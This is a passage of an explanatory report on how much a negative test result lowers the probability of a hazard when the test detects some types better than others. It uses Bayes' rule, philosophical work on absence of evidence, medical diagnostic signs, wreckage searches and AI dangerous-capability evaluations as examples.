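# What a negative test result says about a hazard when the test detects some hazards better than others

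## What is a negative result, and how is its weight measured?

A test for a hazard gives a negative result when it raises no alarm. Cancer screening produces negative results, as do the tests that AI developers run on new models before release. A negative result usually makes the hazard less probable, by an amount that depends on how often the test would have raised an alarm if the hazard had been present. Few tests catch every form of a hazard equally often, so a single negative result can be strong evidence against one form and almost no evidence against another. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, can be used to calculate how much the probability of each form changes.

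Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published negative results of this kind in August 2026. It had tested a new model for dangerous abilities in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm; cyberattacks; the manipulation of people; and a combined area for automating AI research and acting by stealth. In these areas, the company had defined critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The model reached none of them, according to the model card, the fact sheet that comes with a release. On the CBRN levels, the company wrote in *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) that it could "rule out" that the model had reached them "with reasonable confidence".

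The model did reach an alert threshold for CBRN and cyber, which the company sets below the critical level to flag that a model may reach that level before the next assessment. Some of the experts who probed the model's CBRN knowledge got accurate, usable information at every stage of both scenarios they tried. The company still placed the model below the critical level because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

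A successor followed a month later. The company found no meaningful new capabilities in these areas, and in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) it said it was "confident", based on the earlier model's results, that the new model was also unlikely to reach any of the levels. One set of negative results was now supporting judgements about two models. Neither model card contains the numbers a reader would need to work out how much support those results gave.

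### The quantities involved

In this report, a hazard is the dangerous thing a test is meant to detect, such as a disease, a fault in a machine, or a dangerous capability of an AI model. Many hazards come in distinct forms, or hazard types. People who evaluate AI models usually call these types categories, and two examples are CBRN and cyber.

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks that tests whether an AI model can do something, in this case something dangerous. Google DeepMind's earlier *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives examples. To test cyber capabilities, the testers gave the model hard security challenges. It solved 11 of 12 in an older set, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, they used multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and long scenarios in which experts tried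 to extract harmful help. A group of experts then assessed all the evidence together.

A test produces scores, and someone has to apply a threshold or make a judgement to turn them into a positive or negative result. That threshold or judgement is as much a part of the test as the tasks are. For example, the same Gemini 3.7 Flash results in cyber are positive at the alert threshold and negative at the critical level.

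Two numbers describe how a test behaves. Its sensitivity, s, is the probability that it raises an alarm when the hazard is present. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it raises an alarm when the hazard is absent. Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more real hazards but also produces more false alarms, so s and f tend to rise together. Sensitivity is rarely perfect. Google DeepMind acknowledged in its entry on manipulation for Gemini 3.7 Flash that testing environments "may under-elicit capabilities", meaning that testers may draw out less than the model can do.

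The prior is the probability that the hazard is present before the test result comes in, and the posterior is that probability afterwards. Both are easier to work with as odds, the probability that the hazard is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The philosopher Christopher Stephens gives a short derivation of the rule, which starts from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of a hypothesis H given an observation O is

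P(H | O) = P(H and O) / P(O)

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives the example of a card player who glimpses that a card is red and wonders whether it is the ace of hearts. The chance that a card is both red and the ace of hearts is 1/52, and the chance that it is red is 1/2. Dividing the first by the second gives a 1/26 chance that the red card is the ace of hearts.

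The same definition with H and O swapped gives P(H and O) = P(O | H) × P(H). Putting this into the first line produces Bayes' theorem:

P(H | O) = P(O | H) × P(H) / P(O)

Now write the theorem out a second time for "not H" and divide the first version by the second. P(O) appears in both and cancels, which is convenient, since it is often the hardest term to estimate. What remains is the odds form:

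P(H | O) / P(not H | O) = [P(O | H) / P(O | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The left side is the posterior odds and the last bracket is the prior odds. The bracket between them is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observation was under each hypothesis. Let H be "the hazard is present" and O be "the test raised no alarm". A test with sensitivity s misses a hazard that is present with probability 1 − s, and it correctly stays silent in the hazard's absence with probability 1 − f. So for a negative result:

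posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − s)/(1 − f)

The weight of a negative result is the likelihood ratio (1 − s)/(1 − f). If the ratio is 1, the result doesn't change the probability of the hazard. The closer it is to 0, the more the result counts against the hazard. Philosophers have proposed other measures of how strongly evidence bears on a hypothesis, and Stephens notes that they disagree about which is best. The likelihood ratio is practical here because it depends only on the test, so two people with very different priors can still agree on it.

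Suppose a model has a 20% prior probability of having some dangerous capability, and a test with s = 0.9 and f = 0.05 raises no alarm. The likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 1 to 38, or a probability of about 2.6%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such models, 200 have the capability and 800 do not. The test is negative for 20 of the 200 and 760 of the 800. Of these 780 negative results, 20, or one in 39, come from models that have the capability.

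An alarm would have raised the probability instead. The test raises 180 true alarms and 40 false ones, so a model that sets it off has the capability with probability 180/220, or about 82%. Overall, 78% of the models end up at 2.6% and 22% at 82%, which must average to the original 20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the general point in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Read the Sequences). The prior is a weighted average of the two possible posteriors and must lie between them, so anyone who would take an alarm as bad news has to take silence as at least slightly good news.

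How good depends heavily on sensitivity. With the same prior and the same false-alarm rate, a negative result leaves the following:

| Sensitivity (s) | Likelihood ratio of a negative result | Probability of the hazard afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 11.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 17.4% |

A tester would report the same thing in all four rows: no alarm.

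### Three claims that people confuse

People who report negative results tend to shift between three statements: that they found no evidence of the hazard, that the hazard has become less probable, and that they have ruled it out. The Gemini 3 Pro report contains all three.

Google DeepMind wrote there that its CBRN results "do not show evidence" that the model would give attackers of low or medium resources enough help to cause severe harm. On its own, this statement would be just as true if the test had a sensitivity of 0.2, or if nobody had tested the model at all. Stephens gives the example of a drug company that never checked for harmful side effects. The company has no evidence of any, but it has learned nothing about whether they exist.

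The claim that the probability fell is stronger, because it requires a test that was more likely to raise an alarm with the hazard than without it. The report makes this claim about multiple-choice questions, where low scores are "an indirect signal of reduced likelihood" that the model could help someone cause harm. The company's reason is that the knowledge in the questions is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. If so, low scores should be strong evidence against the hazard. Nearly every dangerous model would score high, which makes s close to 1, and many harmless ones would too, which makes f large. With s = 0.98 and f = 0.6, for example, the likelihood ratio of a negative result is 0.05, which is stronger evidence than in the worked example. High scores on the same questions would be much weaker evidence of the hazard, because an alarm would multiply the odds by only 0.98/0.6,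 or about 1.6.

Ruling out a hazard means lowering its probability enough that one can act as though it were absent. Unless the test never misses, a negative result can't bring the probability to zero, so someone has to decide how low is low enough given the harm at stake. A one in 39 chance may be tolerable if the hazard is a nuisance but not if it is a weapon. Whether a negative result rules out a hazard also depends on the prior. The test from the worked example lowers a prior of 50% to 9.5% and a prior of 1% to about 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is the same in both cases, but a cautious person might consider the hazard ruled out only in the second.

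When its evidence and threat models don't let it rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), Google DeepMind sensibly labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds safeguards accordingly. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, was in that position for CBRN until further analysis satisfied the company that the model was below the level. But the summary table for Gemini 3.7 Flash has "not reached" in the last column of every row. The entry is the same for the CBRN levels, which the company excluded with "reasonable confidence" after an alert, and for the manipulation level, where the model never reached the alert threshold. A reader who looks only at that column can't tell how probable each verdict is.

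### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

Much of the confusion comes from the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Brewer, in *Ancient Plates and Pirate Anchors*, traces it to a quarrel among geologists, though people often credit it to astronomers. Close variants appeared in 1887 and 1891, and the full phrase appeared in *The Glacialists' Magazine* in December 1895. The quarrel was over large stray boulders in England, which most geologists thought glaciers had carried there. Henry Howorth thought that Danish pirates had used some of them as anchors. He argued that a glacier should have left a terminal moraine, the bank of debris that builds up at the front of moving ice, and asked where it was. Thomas Sheppard replied that someone had already identified a possible moraine, and that a missing one would not have disproved the ice sheet anyway. He supported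 this second point with the slogan, which he attributed to a fellow geologist, Dugald Bell.

Two years later Bell argued the other way. Some of his colleagues believed that the sea had once covered much of Scotland. Bell answered that a sea at that height would have left beaches, wave-worn cliffs and marine fossils all over the country, and that their absence was evidence against it. His argument was reasonable because his search had a high sensitivity, in the sense used above. A sea over half the country would almost certainly have left marks that a geologist would find, whereas a single moraine might fail to form or might escape notice.

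The phrase reached a wider public through the search for extraterrestrial life. A NASA study of the early 1970s attributed it to the astronomer Martin Rees, and Carl Sagan included it in a list of fallacies in a popular book of 1995, where he blamed arguments from absence on "impatience with ambiguity". Donald Rumsfeld, the US Secretary of Defense, used it at NATO headquarters in June 2002. Stephens presents this as a comment on the failure of UN inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, but the transcript of Rumsfeld's *Press Conference* (2002) shows that he was answering a more general question about terrorism and such weapons. He told reporters that he had gone back over old files and found that countries with large intelligence budgets had missed significant events for two, six, even 13 years after they happened. He was claiming, in effect, that intelligence services had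 low sensitivity. If he was right, an empty intelligence file was only weak evidence that nothing was there, and the slogan was close to the truth.

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is never quite true after a genuine search. Stephens shows that if a sign is more likely with the hazard than without it, then looking for the sign and not finding it must lower the probability of the hazard, unless that probability was already 0 or 1. The philosopher Elliott Sober accepts this but understands why the slogan survives. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* quotes him as observing that when something makes a small difference, "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference". Sagan has a different defence. He was objecting to people who treat a failure to prove something as proof of the opposite, and against them the slogan is correct,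 because a search that can miss things does not prove that there was nothing to find.

Brewer would give missing evidence a larger role than these probabilities allow. Geologists who study the early Earth argue from missing rocks, even though rocks that old seldom survive. Brewer thinks they are right to do so because the argument leads others to investigate what might have destroyed the rocks or kept them from forming. That is a good reason to pursue a hypothesis but not to consider it more probable, and Brewer grants that a hypothesis can be worth pursuing in this way even if it is likely to be false.

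The slogan errs on the side of caution, but Yudkowsky's essay describes a worse mistake. In February 1942, Earl Warren, then a senior official in California, testified at a congressional hearing about Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and took it to mean that saboteurs were waiting for their moment. The absence of sabotage would be evidence of a plot only if plotters were less likely to commit sabotage than people with no plot.

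## When does a negative result leave the probability of a hazard unchanged?

A negative result leaves the probability of a hazard unchanged when the test is equally likely to raise an alarm with or without the hazard (s = f). A negative result lowers the probability if the hazard makes an alarm more likely, and raises it if the hazard makes an alarm less likely. Warren would therefore have had to show that the presence of saboteurs made an alarm less likely.

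The proof takes a few lines. Let p be the prior, strictly between 0 and 1, and let q be the posterior after a negative result. The test stays silent either because it misses a hazard or because there is no hazard and no false alarm, so the total probability of a negative result is

N = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

Bayes' theorem gives q = p(1 − s)/N. Subtracting this from p and simplifying gives the fall in probability:

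p − q = p(1 − p)(s − f)/N

Everything on the right except s − f is positive. p and 1 − p are positive because the prior is neither 0 nor 1, and N is positive because a result that occurred must have had some chance of occurring. So the probability falls if s is greater than f, rises if s is less than f, and stays the same only if they are equal. In the earlier example, with p = 0.2, s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the probability falls by 17.4 percentage points, from 20% to 2.6%.

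The same algebra for an alarm gives a rise of p(1 − p)(s − f)/(1 − N), so when s = f, neither an alarm nor a negative result changes the probability of the hazard. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this link between alarms and negative results, which Yudkowsky also described, the "risk principle". Testers can apply it without numbers, because if they would have dismissed an alarm as meaningless, a negative result can't reassure them.

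### How the two rates come to be equal

The simplest case is that nobody looked, so s and f are both zero. Strevens imagines an expedition to dig for fossils whose truck breaks down on the way. Nobody would treat its lack of fossils as evidence about what once lived at the site.

A report that mentions no alarm is weaker evidence against a hazard if the test may not have been run. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone ran the test, whether or not the hazard is present. If the test has s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the reader should halve both numbers, to 0.45 and 0.025. The likelihood ratio for a report with no alarm is then 0.55/0.975, or about 0.56, which lowers a prior of 20% only to about 12%. If the reader knew that the test had been negative, the probability would fall to 2.6%.

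Sometimes people look for a hazard with an instrument that can't detect it, so a negative result leaves the hazard's probability unchanged. The standard illustration comes from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, in a passage reproduced on the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics site. A man who studies fish casts a net with a two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. When an onlooker objects that small ones would have slipped through the net, he replies that "what my net can't catch isn't fish." Eddington was describing physics, which accepts only knowledge that observation could have supplied.

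In the philosopher Elliott Sober's version of the net example, the holes are ten inches wide and every fish in the catch is longer than that. The question is whether all the fish in the lake are that long or only half of them. The catch would look the same either way, so it isn't evidence for one answer over the other. Sober assumes that the net fills up in both cases. If it filled more slowly in a lake with fewer big fish, the time it took would be evidence, even though the lengths of the fish were not. A tester could show that the net misses small fish by putting one in on purpose, as a positive control.

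Something can also remove the traces before anyone looks. Stephens describes staying in a cabin in the snow with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. A lack of tracks would normally suggest that no bear has come by, but here the snow will be clean either way, so clean snow leaves the probability of a bear unchanged. If the friend also stamped false tracks into the snow on 30% of the days without a bear, f would be 0.3 while s stayed at zero. Clean snow would then raise a prior of 20% to about 26%.

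In all these cases the test never gives a positive result when the hazard is present. A test that is positive fairly often can also be worthless, if it is positive as often in safe cases as in dangerous ones. Doctors who suspect meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, have long looked for Kernig's sign, which is pain or resistance when they straighten the patient's bent leg. In 1909 the physician Brudzinski reported the sign in 57% of patients with bacterial or tuberculous meningitis. For most of the following century, nobody rigorously checked its accuracy on new patients.

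Thomas, Hasbun and colleagues (2002), in *The Diagnostic Accuracy of Kernig's Sign, Brudzinski's Sign, and Nuchal Rigidity*, studied adults who came to an emergency department in New Haven with suspected meningitis. Doctors recorded the signs before taking spinal fluid, which showed who had the disease. They found Kernig's sign in 3 of the 66 patients with meningitis and 8 of the 171 without it, just under 5% of each group. Its absence had a likelihood ratio of 1.0 and so left the probability of meningitis practically unchanged.

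Checking for a stiff neck was no better at detecting meningitis. Doctors found a stiff neck in 24 of 80 patients with meningitis (30%) and 69 of 217 without it (32%). In this sample, finding no stiffness raised the probability of meningitis from 26.9% to 27.5%, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

These signs can be informative in other settings. In *Accuracy of Neck stiffness, Kernig, Brudzinski, and Jolt Accentuation of Headache Signs*, Ala, Rahmani and colleagues (2018) examined 120 patients with suspected meningitis and found the same signs significantly more often in the 45 who had it. In New Haven the doctors had no instructions on how to check for the signs, and most were still in training. So s and f depend on who performs the test and on which population. They can also differ between forms of a disease. For example, all four of the New Haven patients with the most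 severe inflammation had a stiff neck.

### Stephens's conditions and Walton's premise

Stephens gives three conditions under which a search that finds nothing must count against a hypothesis. Uncertainty requires that the searcher isn't already certain the hypothesis is true. Genuine Evidence requires that the sign is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false (s > f). Total Evidence requires that the searcher takes into account everything they know.

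| Case | s | f | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The searcher was already certain | any | any | Uncertainty |
| Nobody looked | 0 | 0 | Genuine Evidence |
| The net's holes are too wide | 0 | 0 | Genuine Evidence |
| A friend covers the tracks | 0 | 0 | Total Evidence, if the searcher forgets the friend; otherwise Genuine Evidence |
| Kernig's sign in New Haven | 5% | 5% | Genuine Evidence |

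Bears generally leave tracks, so a searcher who forgot about the friend would think that the second condition held and be reassured by the clean snow. The searcher would be mistakenly using the sensitivity of looking for tracks in general, when a known fact about this cabin reduces it to zero. In practice, the second and third conditions together require that s be greater than f, given everything the searcher knows.

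An older approach, from the study of informal argument, does without probabilities. Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, defends many everyday inferences from a lack of evidence and criticises others, with the Salem witchcraft trials among his case studies. The inferences he defends rest on more than ignorance. As *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) explains, he thinks they also need positive knowledge, in the form of a conditional premise. Stephens lays the argument out like this:

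- I have no evidence of the hazard.
- If the hazard were present, I would have evidence of it.
- Therefore the hazard is absent.

This argument is valid, and it corresponds to a test that always detects the hazard (s = 1). The likelihood ratio of a negative result is then zero for any false-alarm rate f below 1. The conclusion doesn't follow if the second line instead reads "If the hazard were present, I would *not* have evidence of it". That version corresponds to a test that never detects the hazard (s = 0). A negative result then leaves the probability of the hazard unchanged if the test never gives false alarms, and raises it if the test sometimes does.

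Most real tests lie between the two, so the argument needs a premise about what would happen if the hazard were absent, as well as one about what would happen if it were present. A test with s = 0.9 and f = 0.9 would probably detect the hazard, but a negative result from it leaves the probability of the hazard unchanged, because that result is equally likely whether or not the hazard is present. Probable detection isn't necessary either, since a negative result from a test with s = 0.1 and f = 0 still lowers the odds by a tenth.

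### No change and almost no change

Consider a test with s = 0.01 and f = 0.0001. An alarm multiplies the odds of the hazard by 0.01/0.0001, or 100, which raises the probability from 20% to 96%. A negative result multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.9999, or about 0.99, which lowers the probability from 20% to 19.8%. With a 20% prior, the test raises an alarm in only about one case in 480, so nearly everyone tested gets the result that barely changes the probability.

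The asymmetry arises because the weight of an alarm depends on the ratio of s to f, while the weight of a negative result depends on the difference between them. The likelihood ratio of a negative result can be written as

(1 − s)/(1 − f) = 1 − (s − f)/(1 − f)

A negative result multiplies the odds of a hazard by (1 − s)/(1 − f), where s is the test's sensitivity and f is its false alarm rate. If both rates are small, this factor is close to 1 − (s − f), even if s is many times larger than f. The factor can never be less than 1 − s, because 1 − f can't exceed 1. If f is already small, eliminating the remaining false alarms would make the test's alarms conclusive but would barely change how much a negative result lowers the odds.

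Negative results that each barely change the odds of a hazard can add up to a large change. A hundred independent negative results, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.99, would multiply the odds by 0.37. A hundred empty casts of Eddington's net would not change the odds that the water holds fish smaller than the mesh, because the net cannot catch them.

Sober's main example, which Strevens also discusses, is about fossils. Two living species may share a common ancestor or may have separate origins. If they share one, and evolution is gradual, then creatures intermediate in form between them must once have existed. If they have separate origins, such creatures may or may not have existed; call the probability r. Let a be the probability that an expedition finds a fossil of an intermediate, given that intermediates existed. Assume that a is the same on both hypotheses. Then the expedition finds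 a fossil with probability a under common ancestry and ar under separate ancestry, and the effect on the odds of common ancestry is:

- finding a fossil multiplies them by a/(ar) = 1/r
- finding none multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − ar)

With r = 0.2 and a = 0.01, finding a fossil multiplies the odds by 5, and finding none multiplies them by 0.992. Because 0.992 is less than 1, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is strictly false here, but it is so close to true that Sober thinks people who repeat it are rounding a small effect down to zero. The opposite error is to treat gaps in the fossil record as a serious objection to evolution. Yudkowsky lists this as a fallacy for the same reason in his essay on Read the Sequences.

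If the expedition were certain to find any intermediate that had existed, a would be 1 and an empty-handed return would refute common ancestry outright. What makes the result weak is how rarely animals fossilise and how rarely anyone digs in the right spot. In the first formula those difficulties cancel out, but in the second they don't. (The cancellation is approximate. Sober grants that common ancestry may imply more intermediates, and so more chances to find one.)

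### Is a negative result ever objective evidence?

Strevens thinks Sober's reading of the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence" is unkind to the statisticians who repeat it, since it implies that they are saying something they know is false. He proposes that they mean absence of evidence may give a person reasons to believe that something is absent, but isn't *objective* evidence, which is roughly evidence whose weight investigators can agree on.

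Strevens argues that to work out how much a failed search counts against the intermediate form, investigators need to know how likely the expedition was to find no fossil, both if the form existed and if it didn't. If it never existed, the expedition will certainly find none. If it did exist, the chance of finding none depends on where the animal lived, what preyed on it, how its remains might have been preserved and whether the dig was in the right place. Investigators have to weigh these possibilities by how plausible they find them, so their estimate of the search's sensitivity depends on their priors. They will agree that finding no fossil is evidence against the form's existence, but not on how strong that evidence is. Strevens thinks that agreement on the direction alone is worthless, because it leaves open whether the creature probably never existed or whether people "have not looked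 nearly hard enough".

Nobody can find a fossil of a creature that never existed, so f is zero, and everyone who sees a fossil must accept that the creature existed, whatever they thought the chance of finding one was. Suppose two experts both start with a 20% probability that the creature existed, but one believes that s = 0.9 and the other that s = 0.1. If a search finds a fossil, both probabilities rise to 100%. If it finds nothing, the first expert's probability falls to 2.4% and the second's only to 18.4%.

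This explains well why negative results cause so many arguments, but it doesn't show that they are a lesser kind of evidence. The discovery had an advantage because the test gave no false alarms. If the test's false-alarm rate f were 0.05, an alarm would multiply the first expert's odds by 18 and the second's by 2. By Strevens's standard, that alarm wouldn't be objective evidence either, unless the uncertain factors cancelled out as they do in Sober's example.

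The remedy in both cases is to find s. Thomas and colleagues did this for Kernig's sign by counting, and a doctor who accepts their counts for similar patients must also accept the likelihood ratio those counts give. Even partial agreement about s helps. If the two experts agreed only that s was at least 0.5, with f at 0.05, they would both have to accept that a negative result at least roughly halves the odds.

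Strevens says that objectivity comes in degrees, and he is interpreting the slogan rather than defending it. He concedes that, on his reading, no amount of fruitless searching would count as scientific evidence against something's existence unless the search covered everywhere it could be. He allows that this may "go a little too far."

In *Modeling scientific evidence*, Forber (2010) raises a related worry about Sober's whole approach. The probabilities in a likelihood ratio need a proper foundation, and we must be able to work them out from the hypotheses and the data. Forber thinks the second requirement is especially hard to meet. This makes it hard to state the size of a change in probability, but it is less of an obstacle to stating the direction, which requires only knowing which of s and f is larger.

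### Can absence guide inquiry when nobody expected evidence?

Brewer objects that the probabilistic account leaves out part of what scientists do with a negative result. Geologists disagree by billions of years about when plate tectonics began. Blueschist, ophiolites (slabs of ocean crust pushed up onto land) and rocks altered at ultra-high pressure seem to form only where plates collide or slide under one another, and geologists find them only from about the last billion years. The geologist Robert Stern infers that the current episode of plate tectonics began around then. Brewer thinks that, on the probabilistic account, the absence of older examples should count for very little, because so few traces of any kind survive from so long ago.

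Brewer defends such arguments on the grounds that they prompt research, a position called the Pragmatic View. To reject Stern's inference, for example, his critics have to explain why the rocks are missing. Some answer that erosion removed them, others that a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster, and others that early plate tectonics didn't produce blueschist at all. Geologists can test each of these hypotheses. Brewer adds that a missing trace becomes strong evidence only after people have looked for other explanations and failed to find them, and that they look because someone took the absence seriously.

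This is a persuasive description of how research gets going, but Stern's own arguments are about sensitivity. The abundances of the three kinds of rock rise and fall together over time. He points out that they wouldn't if erosion had destroyed most of the rocks, because erosion should affect each kind differently. He also argues that other traces of plate tectonics survive from about two billion years ago, so traces from the later, quieter period should have survived too. Brewer notes possible gaps in both arguments, such as a catastrophe that destroyed all three kinds of rock at once. If Stern is right, s was higher than geologists thought, and the missing rocks were always stronger evidence than they realized. If he is wrong, the missing rocks were weak evidence even when treated as strong.

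Brewer also says that scientists should act as if the hypothesis were true, and defends this by noting that Bayesians define belief by a willingness to bet. I think the comparison fails because the stakes differ.

A geologist who spends a year exploring a hypothesis that turns out to be false loses a year's work, but someone who acts as if a hazard were absent may remove the safeguards against it. Inquiry can be just as productive when it starts by assuming presence, as when Stern's critics assume that plate tectonics was present and ask why nobody has found the traces. For a hazard, assuming presence is also safer.

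Irurtzun (2025), in *Negative priors and inferences from absence of evidence*, takes a position close to Brewer's on the minds of extinct species. Where there is no evidence that a species had some cognitive capacity, researchers should start from the hypothesis that the species lacked it. This may be a sensible way for archaeologists to set the prior. But if the capacity would have left no trace that anyone could find, then s = f, and a researcher who starts out 90% sure that the species lacked it will still be 90% sure after the search.

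## How should one negative result be spread over several hazard types?

In New Haven, checking for a stiff neck was useless for detecting meningitis as a whole, yet all four patients with the most severe inflammation had a stiff neck. Four patients are very few, but if the pattern is real, a supple neck was good evidence against the severe form even though it was no evidence against meningitis in general. We can see how both can be true by applying Bayes' rule to each type of hazard separately, using the test's sensitivity for that type. The result also depends on whether two types can be present at once.

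### At most one type present

Suppose a hazard has several types and at most one of them is present. Type i has prior probability π_i, and the test has sensitivity s_i for it. The prior probability that a hazard is present is p, the sum of the π_i.

The probability of a negative result is the same sum as for a single hazard, except that each type now has its own term:

P(negative) = Σ π_i(1 − s_i) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

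Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior of each type:

P(type i | negative) = π_i(1 − s_i) / P(negative)

For the hazard as a whole, add up the posteriors. Let s̄ be the average sensitivity, Σ π_i s_i / p, which weights each type by how probable it is before the test. The sum of the π_i(1 − s_i) is then p(1 − s̄), and

P(any hazard | negative) = p(1 − s̄) / [p(1 − s̄) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

This is the formula for a single hazard, with s̄ in place of s. Two tests with the same average sensitivity and the same false-alarm rate therefore leave the same total probability, even if one detects every type equally well and the other misses some types completely. The probabilities of the individual types can still differ greatly, because each has its own s_i in the numerator.

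Take three types and a test that never gives false alarms:

| | Prior | Sensitivity | Prior × chance of silence | After one negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 10% | 0.9 | 1% | 1.1% |
| Type B | 6% | 0.5 | 3% | 3.4% |
| Type C | 4% | 0 | 4% | 4.5% |
| Any hazard | 20% | 0.6 (average) | 8% | 9.1% |
| No hazard | 80% | – | 80% | 90.9% |

The probability of a negative result is 8% + 80%, or 88%, and dividing the fourth column by 0.88 gives the last column. The hazard as a whole is now less than half as probable as before. Type A is nearly ruled out, while type C, initially the least probable of the three, now accounts for half of the remaining probability of a hazard. Type C is also more probable than it was before the test.

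### Why a blind spot can become more probable

Let a be the overall probability of an alarm, 1 − P(negative). Dividing the posterior of type i by its prior gives

posterior / prior = (1 − s_i)/(1 − a)

The right side is greater than 1 exactly when s_i is less than a. So a negative result makes a type more probable if the test detects that type less often than it raises alarms overall. Here a is 12%. Types A and B become less probable because their sensitivities are well above 12%, while type C becomes more probable because its sensitivity is zero.

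The probability of type C rises after a negative result because the test flags some models with A or B but none with C. Of 1,000 AI models with these priors, 100 have type A, 60 have B, 40 have C and 800 have no hazard. The test raises an alarm for 90 of the A models and 30 of the B models, which leaves 880. All 40 C models remain, so the probability of C rises from 4% to 40 out of 880, or 4.5%.

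This illustrates a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats as central to Bayesian reasoning, that evidence supports a hypothesis "by undermining its competitors". The encyclopedia's *Bayes' Theorem* entry says more loosely that data count in favour of a hypothesis if they would be probable were it true. That wording needs care, because a result that is not improbable under a hypothesis can still count against it. If type B is present, a negative result has a 50% chance, but this is below its overall chance of 88%, so B becomes less likely.

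A blind spot is a type that the test detects no more often than it raises false alarms, so its s_i is at most f. If the average sensitivity is above f, a lies between f and that average, and every blind spot becomes more probable after a negative result. Some types that are not blind spots also become more probable. If the test detected type C one time in ten, C's probability would still rise, from 4% to 4.1%.

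Type C can become more probable while the hazard becomes less so, even though anything with type C has the hazard. The hazard can never be less probable than one of its types, but its 9.1% is still above type C's 4.5%. A rule that the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed in the 1940s, the special consequence condition, forbids this combination. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) sets out, the condition requires that evidence confirming a hypothesis also confirm whatever the hypothesis entails. Rudolf Carnap showed in 1950 that the condition fails if "confirm" means "make more probable", as it does in this example.

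The probability of C rises only slightly because an alarm was unlikely. A negative result multiplies the probability of a type that the test can't detect by 1/(1 − a), where a is the probability of an alarm, or by about 1.14 here. This factor is larger when people are nearly certain that some type is present. If the priors of A, B and C were 50%, 30% and 20%, so that some hazard was certain to be present, a negative result would change them to 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%.

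People who search for wreckage are in that position. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and investigators were sure that the wreckage lay within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known position. After two years of failed searches, they asked a team of analysts to map where it was likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) explains that the team represented the possible locations by 75,000 points of equal weight. For each failed search, they multiplied each point's weight by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck there, then divided by the total so that the weights again summed to 1.

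This is the formula for the posterior of type i, with locations in place of hazard types. Failed searches moved probability towards places where the searchers hadn't looked or where their equipment was likely to have missed the wreck, but they could not make it less probable that the wreck was somewhere in the circle. Crews using the resulting map found the wreckage in April 2011, after a week of searching.

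### Types that can occur together

Several hazard types can be present at once, as when a patient has two diseases, whereas a wreck lies in only one place. If each type is present or absent independently, learning about one doesn't change the probability of another. *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (Heckerman, 2013, first presented in 1989) gives the update for a medical program that covered more than 600 diseases. In its model, each disease that is present has its own chance of causing a symptom, and the symptom is absent only if none of them causes it.

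Applied to a test without false alarms, this means that the test stays silent only if every type that is present fails to set it off. Type i fails to set it off if it is absent, which has probability 1 − π_i, or if it is present and the test misses it, which has probability π_i(1 − s_i). Together these come to 1 − π_i s_i. Because the types are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(negative) = Π (1 − π_i s_i)

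For the posterior of type i, replace its factor in the product with π_i(1 − s_i) and divide by P(negative). The factors for all the other types cancel, leaving

P(type i | negative) = π_i(1 − s_i)/(1 − π_i s_i)

A negative result multiplies the odds of type i by 1 − s_i. False alarms from other causes would not change this, as long as s_i counts only the alarms that type i sets off, because the factor 1 − f also cancels. Since 1 − s_i is never above 1, a negative result cannot make any type more probable.

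| | Prior | After, if at most one type can be present | After, if types are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Type B | 6% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Type C | 4% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

If the hazard types are independent, a negative result lowers the probability that at least one is present from 18.8% to 8.0%. The starting probability is below 20% because some cases have more than one type.

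The two models give different probabilities for C after silence because an alarm would affect the probability of C differently in each. If at most one type can be present, an alarm means A or B is present, which rules out C and lowers its probability from 4% to zero. The prior is a weighted average of the probabilities after an alarm and after silence, so silence must raise the probability of C above 4%. If the types are independent, an alarm still means that A or B is present, but C may be present too, still with probability 4%. Silence must therefore also leave C at 4%.

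Negative results are also easier to compute with. Although 600 diseases can occur in 2^600 combinations, Heckerman's formula for an absent symptom has only one factor per disease. A present symptom is harder to handle because the diseases that could have caused it are no longer independent, and evidence for one makes the others less likely. The running time of his algorithm grows exponentially with the number of symptoms present, but only linearly with the number absent.

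### Which model fits a case?

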